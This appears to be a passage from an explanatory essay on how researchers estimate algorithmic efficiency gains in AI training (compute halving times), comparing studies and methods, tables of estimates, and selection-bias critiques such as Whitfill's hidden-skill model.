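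Erdil and Besiroglu fitted one equation to about a hundred image models, so they didn't have to choose a level. Like the language-model equation, it has time trends for progress, but it uses compute directly instead of the number of parameters. The halving time is ln 2 × α_compute/α_year, where α_compute (fitted value 0.154) measures the effect of compute and α_year (0.159) measures the effect of a year of progress. This gives 8.1 months. The average over 100 bootstrap resamples is 8.95 months, with a 95% interval of 3.55 to 25.4 months, usually rounded to "9 months (4 to 25)".

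The image estimate is close to the 8 months for language models, but the two results are not independent, because Erdil and Besiroglu also worked on the language study, which adapted their approach. The image estimate also counts only improvements in the use of compute, not gains in data efficiency, which the same fit puts at 38% a year, with an interval from −47% to 134%.

An earlier study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown found a slower rate with the direct method. They re-implemented 15 image models and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, the leading model of 2012, halved every 16 months. Erdil and Besiroglu partly attribute the gap to AlexNet's low accuracy. But AlexNet's accuracy is about 63%, and their own table gives halving times of 7.5 to 7.7 months for accuracy levels on either side of that. The choice of models and how their compute was measured are therefore more likely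 explanations. Erdil and Besiroglu used published results and deliberately excluded re-implementations.

For language models, Ho and colleagues got halving times of 11.7 and 16.6 months from two direct checks, or yearly gains of 2.0× and 1.7×. Both halving times are longer than the preferred model's 6.1 months. The first is just above that model's 90% interval of 3.3 to 11.3 months, and the second is above its 95% interval of 2.4 to 14.8 months. Both are inside the pooled interval of about 2 to 22 months.

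### One capability scale from many benchmarks

The direct method needs old and new models with scores on the same test, but most tests become too easy within a few years. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by combining 38 benchmarks into a single scale. They assume that a model with capability c gets the following score on a benchmark of difficulty d:

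score = 1/(1 + e^(−s(c − d))).

The slope s describes how quickly scores rise with capability on that benchmark. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. If s is 4, a model half a unit above the difficulty scores 88%, and a model half a unit below it scores 12%. Two models evaluated on different benchmarks can still be compared if enough other models link those benchmarks.

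The researchers fitted this equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models, each with results on at least four benchmarks. Adding the same number to every capability and difficulty would not change the predictions, and neither would stretching the scale and reducing the slopes in proportion. The researchers therefore fixed the difficulty of WinoGrande, a common-sense test, at 0 and its slope at 1. On this scale, the original GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year.

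To separate better methods from greater compute, they used a second equation:

c = k ln F + b.

F is training compute, k measures how much capability rises with compute, and b represents the quality of the methods and data. The efficiency growth rate is the yearly rise in b divided by k, so k plays the same role as the scaling exponents in the perplexity model.

Ho, Denain and colleagues estimated k within families of models that share the same methods and data. This avoids confusing the effect of compute with that of publication date, but only Meta's LLaMA, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families had enough results, with four models each. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, which gives a growth rate of 0.297/0.168, or 1.77. This is equivalent to an efficiency gain of about 6× a year and a halving time of 4.7 months.

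The three families disagree considerably:

| Family used for k | k | Yearly rise in b | Efficiency gain in one year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5× | 2× to 10× |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4× | 1× to 10× |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20× | 7× to 50× |

A lower k makes the estimated progress faster because compute then explains less of the rise in capability, which leaves more to better methods, and because the divisor is smaller. The researchers are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but found no strong reason to exclude it. They give an overall range of 1× to 50×, which covers all three intervals. Epoch AI later listed it as 2× to 50×.

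They also tried several other ways of getting an efficiency gain from the same capability scale:

| Method | k | Efficiency gain in one year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| k from model families (main estimate) | 0.168 | 6× | 1× to 50× |
| Same, but tracking the models with the highest b | 0.168 | 9× | 3× to 40× |
| k from all models, ignoring date | 0.22 | 2.7× | 1.1× to 6.5× |
| Same, but tracking the models with the highest b | 0.22 | 3.5× | 2.6× to 4.8× |
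| Ordinary least squares with compute and date | about 0.12 | 20× | 7× to 40× |
| Direct observation | not needed | 10× (median) | 2× to 400× |

When the fit ignores date, it attributes some of the improvement in methods to compute, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods. This raises k and makes progress look slower. Ordinary least squares, the standard way to fit a straight-line equation, estimates the effects of compute and date together. The published results imply a k of about 0.12, but the fit has the same collinearity problem as the perplexity equation. Adding the date to the equation nearly halves k and raises the efficiency gain from about 3× to 20×.

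The narrowest range in the table, 2.6× to 4.8×, comes from a method the researchers expect to underestimate progress. The range excludes the central estimates from model families, ordinary least squares and direct observation.

Direct observation applies the earlier four-step method to capability ranges 0.3 units wide. From the lowest capability to the highest, the ten ranges with enough data gave yearly gains of 5×, 3×, 400×, 300×, 10×, 40×, 20×, 10×, 2× and 2×. These measurements are not independent, because the ranges overlap. Moving the range from 1.3–1.6 to 1.4–1.7 cuts the gain from 300× to 10×. Progress was slowest at the highest capability levels, unlike in image recognition.

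Lines fitted to so few points can give absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. If efficiency kept improving fivefold every month, it would improve by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, in a year. The researchers consider direct observation less reliable than their main estimate.

### How one line can change an average

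In December 2025, Aaron Scher published another direct estimate for models from 2023 to 2025. Scher measured capability with an index that averages ten benchmarks, and fitted a line for every fifth point on the index. The weighted mean of the slopes gives an efficiency gain of about 60× a year, or a halving time of 2 months. The median gives 16× a year, or a halving time of 3 months.

Much of the gap comes from one line, at an index score of 45, where compute requirements fell at a rate of 30,000× a year. Without that line, the weighted mean would fall from about 60× to 25×. In response to criticism, Scher also removed two models that used unusually large amounts of compute, Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model. This lowered the weighted mean to 44× but left the median at 16×. The median is therefore the better summary of these lines, although both figures depend on the same compute estimates.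 The direct method is especially sensitive to underestimates, because a model whose compute is underestimated can set a false record for efficiency.

Scher's overall judgment was that catch-up progress is 20× a year, with an 80% range of 2× to 200×. Catch-up progress is how quickly developers can reproduce an existing capability with less compute. Developers who are catching up can use text or other outputs from stronger models, so they may save much more compute than developers at the frontier can.

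### Working backwards from task length

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, used METR's time horizon as the measure of performance. This is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. If the horizon grows at a rate h and training compute at a rate g_C, the efficiency growth rate is

g = h/ε − g_C.

The elasticity ε is the percentage increase in time horizon from 1% more compute with the same methods. Dividing h by ε gives the growth of effective compute, and subtracting g_C leaves the part due to greater efficiency.

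Whitfill and colleagues found an elasticity of about 0.45 by comparing different sizes of two model families, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1. They adjusted the compute figures because the balance between parameters and data varied across sizes. METR's horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, a growth rate of 1.19 per year. Dividing that rate by the elasticity, effective compute would have grown at a rate of about 2.6 per year.

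The published efficiency growth rate is 1.265 per year, with a 95% interval of 0.667 to 3.614. Efficiency therefore grows about 3.5× a year and the halving time is 6.6 months, with an interval of 2.3 to 12.5 months. This rate implies that training compute grew at a rate of roughly 1.35 per year, or 3.9× a year.

The result is sensitive to the elasticity. With the same growth in time horizons and compute, an elasticity of 0.35 would give a halving time of about 4 months, and 0.60 would give about 13 months. Whitfill and colleagues included the elasticity's estimated sampling error in their interval, but they caution that two model families may not represent other models.

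Most of the gap between their estimate and the 20× that Ho, Denain and colleagues got with the Llama 3.1 value of k seems to come from different rates of capability growth. Ho and colleagues found that a one-unit rise in capability multiplies the time horizon by e^3.69, so an elasticity of 0.45 corresponds to a k of about 0.12, nearly the same as for Llama 3.1. But in data from 2023 onwards, capability rose by 0.55 units a year on their scale, equivalent to a time horizon that doubled every four months instead of every seven. With that faster growth and the same elasticity and growth in compute, the formula gives an efficiency gain of about 23× a year.

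### Which disagreements come from the specification

These estimates differ in what they measure, which models they include and how they analyse the data. Only the differences in analysis reflect specification sensitivity. The table shows central estimates with 95% intervals, except in the first row, which has a 90% interval.

| Estimate | Measure of performance | Models | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
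| Ho and colleagues, pooled | Perplexity after pre-training | 2012 to 2023 | 7.5 months (1.7 to 22.5) |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Image-recognition accuracy | From 2012 | 9 months (4 to 25) |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, least squares | Combined benchmark scores | From 2023 | 2.8 months (2.3 to 4.3) |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Length of completed tasks | 2019 to 2025 | 6.6 months (2.3 to 12.5) |

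Perplexity, image accuracy and benchmark scores can improve at different rates, so estimates based on them could disagree even with perfect data. Benchmark scores also reflect some post-training, which the perplexity study leaves out. Distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger "teacher" model, can also make the estimates differ. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute. Ignoring the teacher's compute would make this an efficiency gain of more than thirtyfold. The main benchmark estimate excludes distilled models where the researchers could identify them, while Scher's includes them.

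The direct method gave a halving time of 16 months in one study of image recognition and about 7.7 months in another, probably because the studies chose different models. Capability has grown faster since 2023, which explains much of the gap between the task-length estimate and the 20× estimate. An analyst could produce a similar gap with a single specification by changing only the period.

The estimates from the combined benchmark scale show most clearly how much the result depends on the estimation method. The yearly gain ranges from 2.7× to 20× depending on how the analyst estimates k, which corresponds to halving times of 8.4 and 2.8 months. The choice of method may not explain the whole difference, because the slower estimate tracks only models at the capability frontier.

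Another method, used in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026), separates progress shared by all developers from advantages specific to each one. Shared progress raised efficiency 7.5-fold over the study's period, while frontier training compute grew nearly 5,000-fold. On a logarithmic scale, shared efficiency grew about a quarter as fast as compute. With an 8-month halving time and fivefold yearly growth in compute, the ratio would be about two-thirds. Efficiency differed between developers by as much as 61-fold, so an estimate of shared progress may leave out a large part of the gains at the best companies.

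A statistical model fitted to past savings can also miss limits on future ones. The usual assumption is that capability is efficiency multiplied by compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme alternative in which better methods help only if the training run is large enough to use them. Under this alternative, capability can't rise above T² when compute is fixed at T, so the compute needed for a capability of 10^6 could fall to 1,000 units but no lower, however much the methods improve. A line fitted to the early savings would give a halving time but wouldn't show this limit.

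Published summaries often combine these different kinds of estimate. *The Closing Window* (2026) gives a range of 3× to 60× a year, citing the perplexity study, Anson Ho's later judgment about all training and Scher's estimate of catch-up progress. The ends of this range are roughly central estimates of different quantities, so the range is not a confidence interval for any of them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives roughly 2× to 6×, citing a single 2024 study. This range matches the interval from the preprint's preferred model but is much narrower than the later pooled interval.

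### Pooling estimates from different studies

Forecasters often need a single distribution, even when the available studies measure different things. For a model of self-sustaining AI progress, Tadepalli pooled four estimates:

| Source | Growth rate per year | Halving time | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling prices for running open models, adjusted for hardware | 1.17 | 7.1 months | 1/2 |
| Pre-training of language models | 0.99 | 8.4 months | 1/6 |
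| Gains in small experiments that did not depend on scale | 0.09 | 7.7 years | 1/6 |
| Image recognition | 0.92 | 9 months | 1/6 |

The weighted average is 0.92. The largest weight goes to the cost of running models because that determines how many AI researchers a fixed supply of computers could support. The average deliberately combines different quantities, so it is not an estimate of the halving time of training compute.

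Tadepalli sets the width of the pooled distribution by averaging the widths of the four sources' distributions on a logarithmic scale, which leaves out the disagreement between their central estimates. If one study found a rate of 0.1 and another 1.2, both with narrow intervals, the method would give a fairly narrow interval around 0.65, which neither study supports. The third source has no published interval, so Tadepalli gives it the relative uncertainty of the pre-training estimate. That estimate comes from the 2024 preprint, whose interval is much narrower than the later pooled one.

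Another option is to draw from each source's distribution in proportion to its weight, which preserves the disagreement between them. With Tadepalli's inputs, this would widen the 95% interval from 0.42–2.02 to about 0.07–2.5 per year. Halving times would then range from about 3 months to 10 years, instead of 4 to 20 months. Nearly all of the widening at the slow end comes from the third source.

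The wider distribution would hardly change the estimated probability that efficiency grows fast enough for self-sustaining acceleration. In the central case, this requires efficiency to grow by more than 0.86 per year, the growth rate of research staff. By a rough calculation, 57% of the distribution is above this rate with Tadepalli's method and 58% with the alternative.

Anson Ho made a less formal estimate in a 2026 essay for Epoch AI. After reviewing the published estimates, he judged that efficiency improves about 10× a year, with an 80% range of 2× to 50×. This corresponds to a halving time of about 3.6 months, with a range of 2.1 to 12 months. Unlike the 8-month estimate, his estimate covers all training, including post-training, and concerns recent progress. Ho thinks progress may have sped up with the recent growth of post-training, so both figures could be right.

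His range is a personal belief, which he suggests could change from day to day. In support, he notes that multiple approaches suggest gains of several times a year. He also compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a much newer OpenAI model that used about the same training compute but scores much higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. That comparison implies a gain of only 2× to 5× a year.

Ho's comparison of GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3 also makes a gain of 10× a year hard to believe. The models came out almost six years apart, so at that rate the newer model's methods would be about a million times as efficient. Their designs do not look different enough to explain such a gain. Ho suggests that better training data and methods that work especially well at large scale account for much of it, but he is not sure their effects are large enough.

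## Testing for bias that the interval leaves out

The halving-time equation treats all developers as having equally good methods at any given date. If developers who use more compute also have better or worse methods, the estimate is biased. The bootstrap interval doesn't widen to account for this bias, because every resample is drawn from the same models and so contains the same relationship between methods and compute.

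Pooling several equations doesn't help either, because equations that share an assumption can agree closely and all be wrong for the same reason. None of the 15 main equations that Ho and colleagues compared allows for differences in skill between developers.

### A hidden difference in skill

Whitfill made this criticism in 2025 and added two hidden terms to the equation, ε_N and ε_D:

L = E + A/(e^(ε_N) N)^α × e^(−α_year t) + B/(e^(ε_D) D)^β × e^(−β_year t).

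The hidden terms describe how efficiently a developer uses parameters and data compared with the average at that date. If ε_D is 0.69, the developer gets as much from its dataset as an average developer would from one twice as large. Both terms average zero and have no trend over time, because any trend would count as progress.

If the hidden terms were unrelated to N and D, they would only add noise. Whitfill expects a relationship, because developers can test their methods in small experiments before they decide how much compute to use. The relationship could be positive or negative. A team that is good at data engineering may both collect more data and learn more from each token. But a developer with better methods may beat its rivals with a modest dataset, and so have little reason to collect a larger one.

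The bias is easiest to follow in the one-term version of the equation, which keeps only the data term:

ln L = ln B − β ln D − β_year t − β ε_D.

An analyst can't observe the last term, so the fit uses only ln D and t. Let r be the amount by which ε_D rises when ln D rises by one, among models of the same date. If r is 0.3, developers with ten times as much data are also about twice as efficient. Let g be the true efficiency growth rate and d the yearly growth of ln D. In a large sample, Whitfill's result is equivalent to

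fitted exponent = β(1 + r)

fitted growth rate = (g − rd)/(1 + r).

When r is positive, the fit attributes some of the effect of developers' skill to their larger datasets, which makes the exponent too high. Dataset growth then seems to explain too much of the fall in loss over the years, so the estimated time trend is too small. Both errors make the halving time too long. When r is negative, the errors reverse and the halving time is too short.

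### An example with two developers

Suppose the true halving time is 12 months. Two developers, A and B, double their datasets every year, and A always uses four times as much data as B. Each developer's effective data therefore grows fourfold a year, twofold from larger datasets and twofold from better methods.

Now suppose A's methods are also twice as efficient as B's. A's models perform as if they had eight times as much effective data, but the analyst sees only a fourfold difference in dataset size. Two doublings of data seem to improve performance as much as three actually would, so the fitted exponent is 1.5 times too high. Each yearly doubling of the datasets then appears to account for 1.5 of that year's two doublings in effective data. This leaves half a doubling for better methods, which dividing by the inflated exponent reduces to a third of a doubling per year, so the estimated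 halving time is three years.

| A's methods compared with B's | Fitted halving time | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as efficient | 36 months | 33 to 39 months |
| Equally efficient | 12 months | 11 to 13 months |
| Half as efficient | 4 months | 3.7 to 4.3 months |

The intervals apply if each developer publishes ten models a year for ten years, the true exponent is 0.3, and random errors in the loss are about 5%. With ten times as many models, the first interval would narrow to about 35 to 37 months, which is still far above 12 months.

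Cross-validation wouldn't detect the bias. The biased equation predicts left-out losses as well as the random errors allow, because larger datasets in this example do go with lower losses to the extent that the fit implies. Only the part of skill that is unrelated to scale adds to the prediction error.

### Simulations with a known answer

Whitfill also ran simulations in which the true rate of progress was set to 0.45 per year. The simulations used the actual dataset sizes and publication dates from Ho and colleagues' data, but artificial losses. The data exponent was 0.37, the value from controlled experiments. Each model received a random ε_D that had no time trend but a chosen correlation with ln D. Whitfill ran 1,000 simulations for each correlation, from −1 to 1, and fitted the one-term equation to the results.

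| Correlation between skill and dataset size | Fitted growth rate per year | Fitted halving time |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.93 | 9 months |
| 0 (no bias) | 0.45 | 18 months |
| 0.5 | 0.165 | 50 months |

With a correlation of −0.5, a true halving time of 18 months appears to be 9 months, close to the published estimate for language models.

Whitfill warns against taking the exact figures too seriously, because they depend on how much skill varies. The simulations set the standard deviation of ε_D to half the average progress since the reference date. If the average model came out seven years after that date, one standard deviation would be a factor of almost five in efficiency. There is some evidence for such a wide spread. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* found that, after adjusting for compute, release period and developer, the model at the 90th percentile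 used compute 41 times as efficiently as the one at the 10th. If efficiency is roughly normal on a logarithmic scale, one standard deviation would be a factor of about four.

These simulations test for bias in a simple regression, not in the full method behind the published interval. A more complete test would generate artificial losses for all the models in the dataset, then repeat the whole analysis, including the choice of equation and the bootstrap. Doing this many times would show how often a 90% interval contains the true halving time.

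Ho, Denain and colleagues ran this kind of check on a different method, which detects accelerations in AI capability. On artificial data with no acceleration, the method still detected one 38% of the time on average. Such tests need few resources and can reveal that a method is unreliable, but the analyst has to assume a correlation between skill and scale and can't learn the real one from the simulation.

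### Bounds under assumed correlations

Whitfill's formula can also be turned around to find the true growth rate for any assumed value of r:

true growth rate = fitted growth rate + r × (fitted growth rate + d).

Whitfill doesn't report such bounds, but the simulation results imply that d is about 0.95, meaning datasets grew about 2.6-fold a year. The next table shows the results of applying the formula to the preferred model's fitted growth rate of 1.25 per year. These results are rough because the formula comes from the one-term equation and the preferred model has two terms.

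| r | Efficiency of a developer with ten times the data | True halving time |
|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 0.4× | 22 months |
| −0.25 | 0.56× | 12 months |
| 0 | 1× | 6.6 months |
| 0.25 | 1.8× | 4.6 months |
| 0.4 | 2.5× | 3.9 months |

If developers with ten times as much data were a little over half as efficient as others, the true halving time would already be outside the preferred model's 90% interval of 3.3 to 11.3 months.

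The formula can also be used to test Whitfill's rough suggestion that progress might be overstated ninefold, which is based on the gap between the experimental exponent and the preprint's. In the preprint's fit, the one-term equation implies that loss fell by about 7% a year. With an exponent of 0.37 and datasets growing 2.6-fold a year, larger datasets alone should have lowered loss by about 30% a year. For loss to have fallen by only 7%, efficiency would have had to drop by about half every year, which is absurd. Selection bias therefore can't explain the whole gap between the exponents.

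### Ho's response

Anson Ho accepted the criticism in his 2026 essay for Epoch AI, agreeing that the assumption of equal software quality across developers is "clearly false". He wrote that the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower than the estimate in his paper, and called this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". Growth nine times slower would reduce a yearly gain of 2.8× to 12%.

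Ho still thinks there is a decent case that efficiency improves several-fold each year, mainly because different methods all suggest rapid progress and he doubts this is a coincidence. He adds that the estimates fit with those for image recognition and with figures from AI companies, and he cites the comparison between GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b.

The two models in the case study have different MMLU scores, so Ho had to convert the difference into compute, using the relationship between compute and MMLU scores among OpenAI's non-reasoning GPT models. Newer GPT models used better methods as well as more compute, so this relationship probably overstates the effect of compute, which would make the estimated gain of 2× to 5× a year too low. If gpt-oss-20b learned from the outputs of larger models, ignoring their compute would bias the estimate upward.

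The company figures add little. The essay lists one from Anthropic, a gain of 3× a year from post-training, but Anthropic calls it an informal estimate and does not explain it.

### How independent the methods are

The language and image studies are the least independent. They share authors and a basic approach, and both assume that all developers are equally efficient at a given date. Tadepalli counts them as separate sources in a pooled estimate, but the same selection bias could affect both.

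Tracking the least compute needed to reach a fixed score doesn't use the scaling exponent, so Whitfill's formula doesn't apply. But this method has its own selection problem, because the first model to reach a score and the later model that needs the least compute may come from developers with very different skills. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* gives an example from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The first model to score 15% came from Google, and a later model from Nvidia reached that score with a fiftieth of the compute. On a logarithmic scale, progress shared by the whole field accounted for about half of this gain, and nearly all the rest came from the difference between the two companies.

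The estimates from combined benchmark scores and task length measure the effect of compute within model families. This protects well against Whitfill's bias, because any skill that models in a family share cancels out. However, both estimates use the Llama 3.1 family and Epoch AI's compute figures, so they are not independent.

The benchmark data also allow a rough test for selection bias. An ordinary regression on compute and date gives an exponent of about 0.12, compared with an average of 0.168 within families. Whitfill's formula then gives an r of about −0.27, which would mean that developers using more compute are less efficient and that the regression overstates progress. This would help explain why the regression gives a faster rate than the family method. The evidence is weak because there are only three families and one of them also has an exponent of 0.12.

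*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives a measure that needs no scaling exponent. It reports that the training time needed to match GPT-2's pre-training loss fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5× a year, and attributes the drop to algorithmic progress. At 12% a year, the total gain over those seven years would have been only 2.2×. The comparison covers one low level of performance, and methods tuned for that level may help less at larger scales. The result is still much stronger evidence against a ninefold overstatement than another regression on published models would be.

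### Giving each developer its own constant

Developer fixed effects let an analyst adjust for stable differences in skill. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* used them on 809 language models from late 2022 to early 2025:

ln(y/(1 − y)) = constant + b log₁₀ C + period effect + developer effect + error.

Here y is a model's score on MMLU-Pro, adjusted for random guessing, and b is the effect of using ten times as much compute. Ten large developers each have their own constant. The others fall into three groups based on size, and each group shares a constant. A period effect of p is equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(p/b).

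The next table converts the published coefficients into halving times. It compares the first period, centred on spring 2023, with the last, centred on late 2024.

| Models in the fit | Number | b | Shared efficiency gain | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 809 | 0.79 | 7.5× | 7 months |
| Large developers | 122 | 0.89 | 2.2× | 17 months |
| Large developers, above-median compute | 61 | 0.47 | 51× | 3 months |
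| Large developers, below-median compute | 61 | 1.10 | 1.7× | 25 months |

The result for all models is close to the usual estimate, but the others range from 3 to 25 months. The period effects in the second and fourth rows are not statistically significant. The estimate is therefore unstable even with developer effects included, and the effect of compute still varies greatly with the choice of models. Every fit in the table includes developer effects, so the results don't show how much they changed the estimate of progress.

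The study also checked whether a developer's efficiency was related to the size of its models. Developers of larger models appeared less efficient, a pattern that would make progress look too fast, but the relationship was not statistically significant. The compute figures for some large proprietary models are also only rough outside estimates.

Fixed effects can't remove differences between models from the same developer, or account for changes in a developer's skill relative to its rivals. They also require each developer to publish models of different sizes at around the same time. They would fail completely in the example with developers A and B, because each developer's datasets double every year, so comparing its own models can't separate the effect of data from the effect of time. The halving-time dataset would pose a similar problem, since the main analysis keeps at most three models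 per paper.

### Experiments at the same compute

An experiment avoids this selection problem because the researcher, not the developer, decides how much compute each method gets. Gundlach and colleagues compared old and new methods this way at a small scale, and Patel and Han did so at a larger scale.

The main obstacle is computing power. Small experiments need long extrapolations to today's training runs and may understate the benefit of newer methods. In the LessWrong discussion *revisiting algorithmic progress*, a commenter points out that techniques for training large models often do worse than older ones when researchers scale them down. Researchers also have to tune the old method as carefully as the new one, or the measured gain will be too large.

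The same commenter suggests that models with unusual amounts of compute or data for their year would help separate progress from scale. This works only if the reason for the unusual budget is unrelated to the developer's skill. Whitfill suggests looking for events that changed developers' compute but not the quality of their methods. A lottery for time on a public supercomputer would be a good example. A chip shortage would be less useful, because it might push developers to improve their methods.

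AI companies could run the most informative experiments, because they have the old training methods and enough compute to test them at large scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* lists algorithmic efficiency growth inside these companies among the biggest unknowns that their data could help resolve. A company could retrain a model from several years ago at a few sizes and publish how much less compute its current methods need, without revealing how those methods work.
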